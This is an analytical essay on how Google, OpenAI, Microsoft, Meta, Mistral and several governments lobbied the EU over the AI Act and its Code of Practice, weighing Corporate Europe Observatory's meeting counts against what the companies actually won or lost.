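Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets. The Observatory calls the industry's access "privileged and disproportionate" and says lobbyists treated the Commission as a way to influence the trilogues, where its official role was to mediate. Meetings peaked in June and July, just after Parliament adopted its position.

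The group gives no separate figure for Breton's meetings. One trip by a chief executive could add several meetings to the total. Vranken writes in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Pichai met three commissioners in a single day, which may account for three of Google's ten meetings.

The count does not cover the whole year either, because the group published it during the trilogues. The group explains its method only for a parallel count of meetings held by members of Parliament. For that count, it used data collected on 12 October 2023, selected entries mentioning AI and sorted the lobbyists using public information. Industry had 185 of those 277 parliamentary meetings, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022.

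In late 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory put industry's share of Commission meetings at 86%, but in March 2024 it gave 78% for the same year without explaining the difference (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Eleven more meetings by December, none of them with companies, could explain the drop, but so could a different way of sorting organisations. Both shares are higher than industry's 71% share of Commission meetings on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (192 of 271), as reported in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

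Vranken, who works for Corporate Europe Observatory, wants the EU to restrict technology companies' lobbying as it restricted the tobacco industry's. The comparison is weak because regulators need technology companies' technical knowledge in a way that public health officials did not need cigarette makers'.

### The case for talking to companies

Regulators need information from AI companies, and the planned session with Altman on datasets was one attempt to get it. Commission staff had also wanted more from OpenAI in 2022. According to Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), one official complained after a first meeting that June that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Three months later OpenAI sent a policy paper, which it told Perrigo EU policymakers had requested.

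The companies choose what to tell officials. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission and said it could adjust the model's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. As Perrigo points out, researchers had shown that the right prompts could get round such refusals. Officials are more likely to hear this if they also meet independent researchers, but only one of the 97 meetings counted was with such researchers. Officials could still have learned it from published work or from more junior colleagues.

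In April 2026, Breton testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign digital technology (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2026). He said there was nothing wrong with lobbying as long as it was transparent, and that officials should not take what they hear at face value. He said lobbyists could contribute while he was consulting on a draft and could then approach members of Parliament, but that lobbying "must stop" once the trilogues began.

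Breton's own office did not follow that rule. He met Zuckerberg and Altman just as the trilogues were starting. He could reply that those meetings were about the AI Pact and implementing the Act, not its wording. That defence is harder to make for his advisers' October meeting with Google, which the Commission recorded as a meeting on the Act.

Breton publicly refused to bargain over the rules, but that is weak evidence of what he said in private. The fact that he met with the companies is also weak evidence that he conceded anything. Comparing what the companies asked for with what they got, and when, is a better test of their influence.

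### What changed before Breton's meetings

OpenAI's clearest success came before Breton met Pichai or Altman. In September 2022 it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo obtained from the Commission. At the time, lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It made three more specific requests:

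- to drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work;
- to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions;
- to let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

By June 2023 OpenAI had most of what it wanted. Parliament's text did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default and left out the amendment. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." The June text was Parliament's opening position for the trilogues, although Perrigo calls it final.

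In March 2023, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act still wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of the year, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that spring, Parliament moved to a separate, lighter set of duties for foundation models. Lobbying may well have contributed, but some members had their own objections to the high-risk proposal. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said it would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all".

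Breton's meetings with Pichai and Altman cannot explain a change made before they took place. The companies had been pressing the point long before the meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, they lobbied the Commission while it drafted its proposal and later fought to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act.

### What the companies won and lost in the trilogues

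After June, the companies tried to change the duties Parliament wanted to place on foundation models. Google, Microsoft and Meta sent detailed papers to national governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained copies from Sweden through freedom of information requests. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and followed the format of the negotiators' working document, with a column for "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go.

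The deal reached in December 2023, which became law in 2024, sets two levels of obligations for developers of general-purpose models. Developers must generally document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against attack. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to belong to this group.

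| What the company wanted | Who asked | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk label for general-purpose systems by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Won, mostly before the trilogues |
| Rules on uses of AI, not on the underlying models | OpenAI, Microsoft | Lost: model developers have duties of their own |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly won: the heaviest duties are limited to them |
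| No special tier for the most advanced models | Google | Lost |
| No requirement to involve independent experts | Microsoft | Won: developers can do the testing themselves |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Lost: they must publish a summary of training content |
| Transparency duties only for images, audio and video, or for deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Lost: the duties also cover chatbots and generated text |
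| Less reporting on environmental impact | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly won: developers document energy use |

Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal "a major victory" for the largest developers. That description is fair for the rules on risk assessment. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The Act kept a duty of this kind only for the most powerful models, and the group said GPT-4 was then the only one above the computing-power threshold. Developers have since used far more computing power, so the threshold now covers more models. But the companies lost on copyright, where Google, Microsoft and Meta had all asked for the disclosure rule to be removed.

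The companies' defeats on copyright and marking also fit what Breton says he wanted. He told the French inquiry that he had argued strongly for watermarking and for letting authors and composers know whether developers train models on their work. His account is self-interested, but he had raised watermarking with both Zuckerberg and Altman in June 2023. If he was privately helping the companies, he did not succeed on these points.

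The change most clearly linked to the Commission concerns high-risk systems. The Commission's original draft automatically classified any system used in a listed area, such as employment or education, as high-risk. Parliament's version let companies seek an exemption by notifying the authorities that they believed their system posed no significant harm. During the trilogues, the Commission proposed a compromise that set conditions for the exemption and let companies judge for themselves whether they met them. More than a hundred civil society groups objected, and Parliament's lawyers warned that it gave companies too much discretion, but negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October.

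Companies had lobbied for self-assessment for years, so the compromise is the best example of the Commission moving towards their position. But Parliament was open to self-assessment before the Commission was, and no released document connects the compromise to Breton's meetings.

Some companies also appear to have known more about the trilogues than the public did. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments an updated position asking that the rules cover only "the most capable category". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. That seems likely, but the information could have come from Parliament, the Commission or any of the 27 governments.

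### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The strongest pressure in the last weeks came from France, Germany and Italy. On 10 November 2023 the talks stalled because they rejected the tiered rules that Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft had told the Commission much the same, and so did Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, he compared foundation models to a programming language, which nobody regulates just because criminals can write malware in it.

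Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had excellent access to their national governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November. Mistral's co-founder and adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022, and President Macron invited the company to dinner. Another guest at the dinner, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce it the next. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's DG CONNECT, also met Mistral just over two months after the company was founded.

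In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published in December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory blamed the three governments' turnaround on the largest technology companies and their visiting chief executives. By March 2024 the group was writing that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales", and it cited reports that Google and Microsoft had lobbied less towards the end. The later explanation is more convincing, because France and Germany had AI companies of their own to protect and so had a reason to change position without pressure from Pichai or Altman.

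The two versions would be consistent if Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in the company in February 2024. Green members of Parliament asked Breton and Vestager to look into this. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the two companies were already negotiating while Mistral was lobbying against the rules. The overlap gave Mistral a reason to disclose the talks, but it does not show that Mistral was acting on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose rules on the models it was building.

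Whether the governments succeeded depends on what the final Act is compared with. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* says France tried "unsuccessfully" to weaken the Act, while Corporate Europe Observatory calls the three-country front "largely successful". The governments failed to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the Act, but they helped to make it much lighter than Parliament's text. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

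O is less satisfied. In testimony published as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said it made no sense to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, regardless of how people used them. He also denied changing his views after leaving government. Corporate Europe Observatory says he did change them, and quotes him saying in 2022, while still a minister, "we need more regulation".

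In November 2023, while the talks were deadlocked, Breton told the newspaper La Tribune that it was normal for Mistral to lobby but that "we are not fooled", because the company was defending its business and not the general interest. He said that OpenAI, too, was defending its own interests. In 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the French inquiry's questioning, read his comments on Mistral back to him and asked who had lobbied for the company. Breton said that several people had, but that he no longer remembered their names.

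Breton's criticism of lobbyists counts against the idea that he was on the companies' side in the final weeks. But it was selective, since he told them to respect the trilogues shortly after his own advisers had met OpenAI and Google.

### The argument over the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, and they started in September 2024, the month Breton resigned. About 1,000 participants could comment.

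In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl made the same complaint about access as in 2023. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, they found that model developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies were mostly limited to using emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform. The two groups said this had helped the companies weaken the rules.

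This time the Commission answered through its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. If the groups described the workshops correctly, his claim of equal opportunity is hard to accept. The Commission could have defended separate sessions openly, since the Code is for model developers and they know best what following it would cost them. But publishers whose books and articles developers use for training also have a direct interest in the Code, and they did not get their own workshops.
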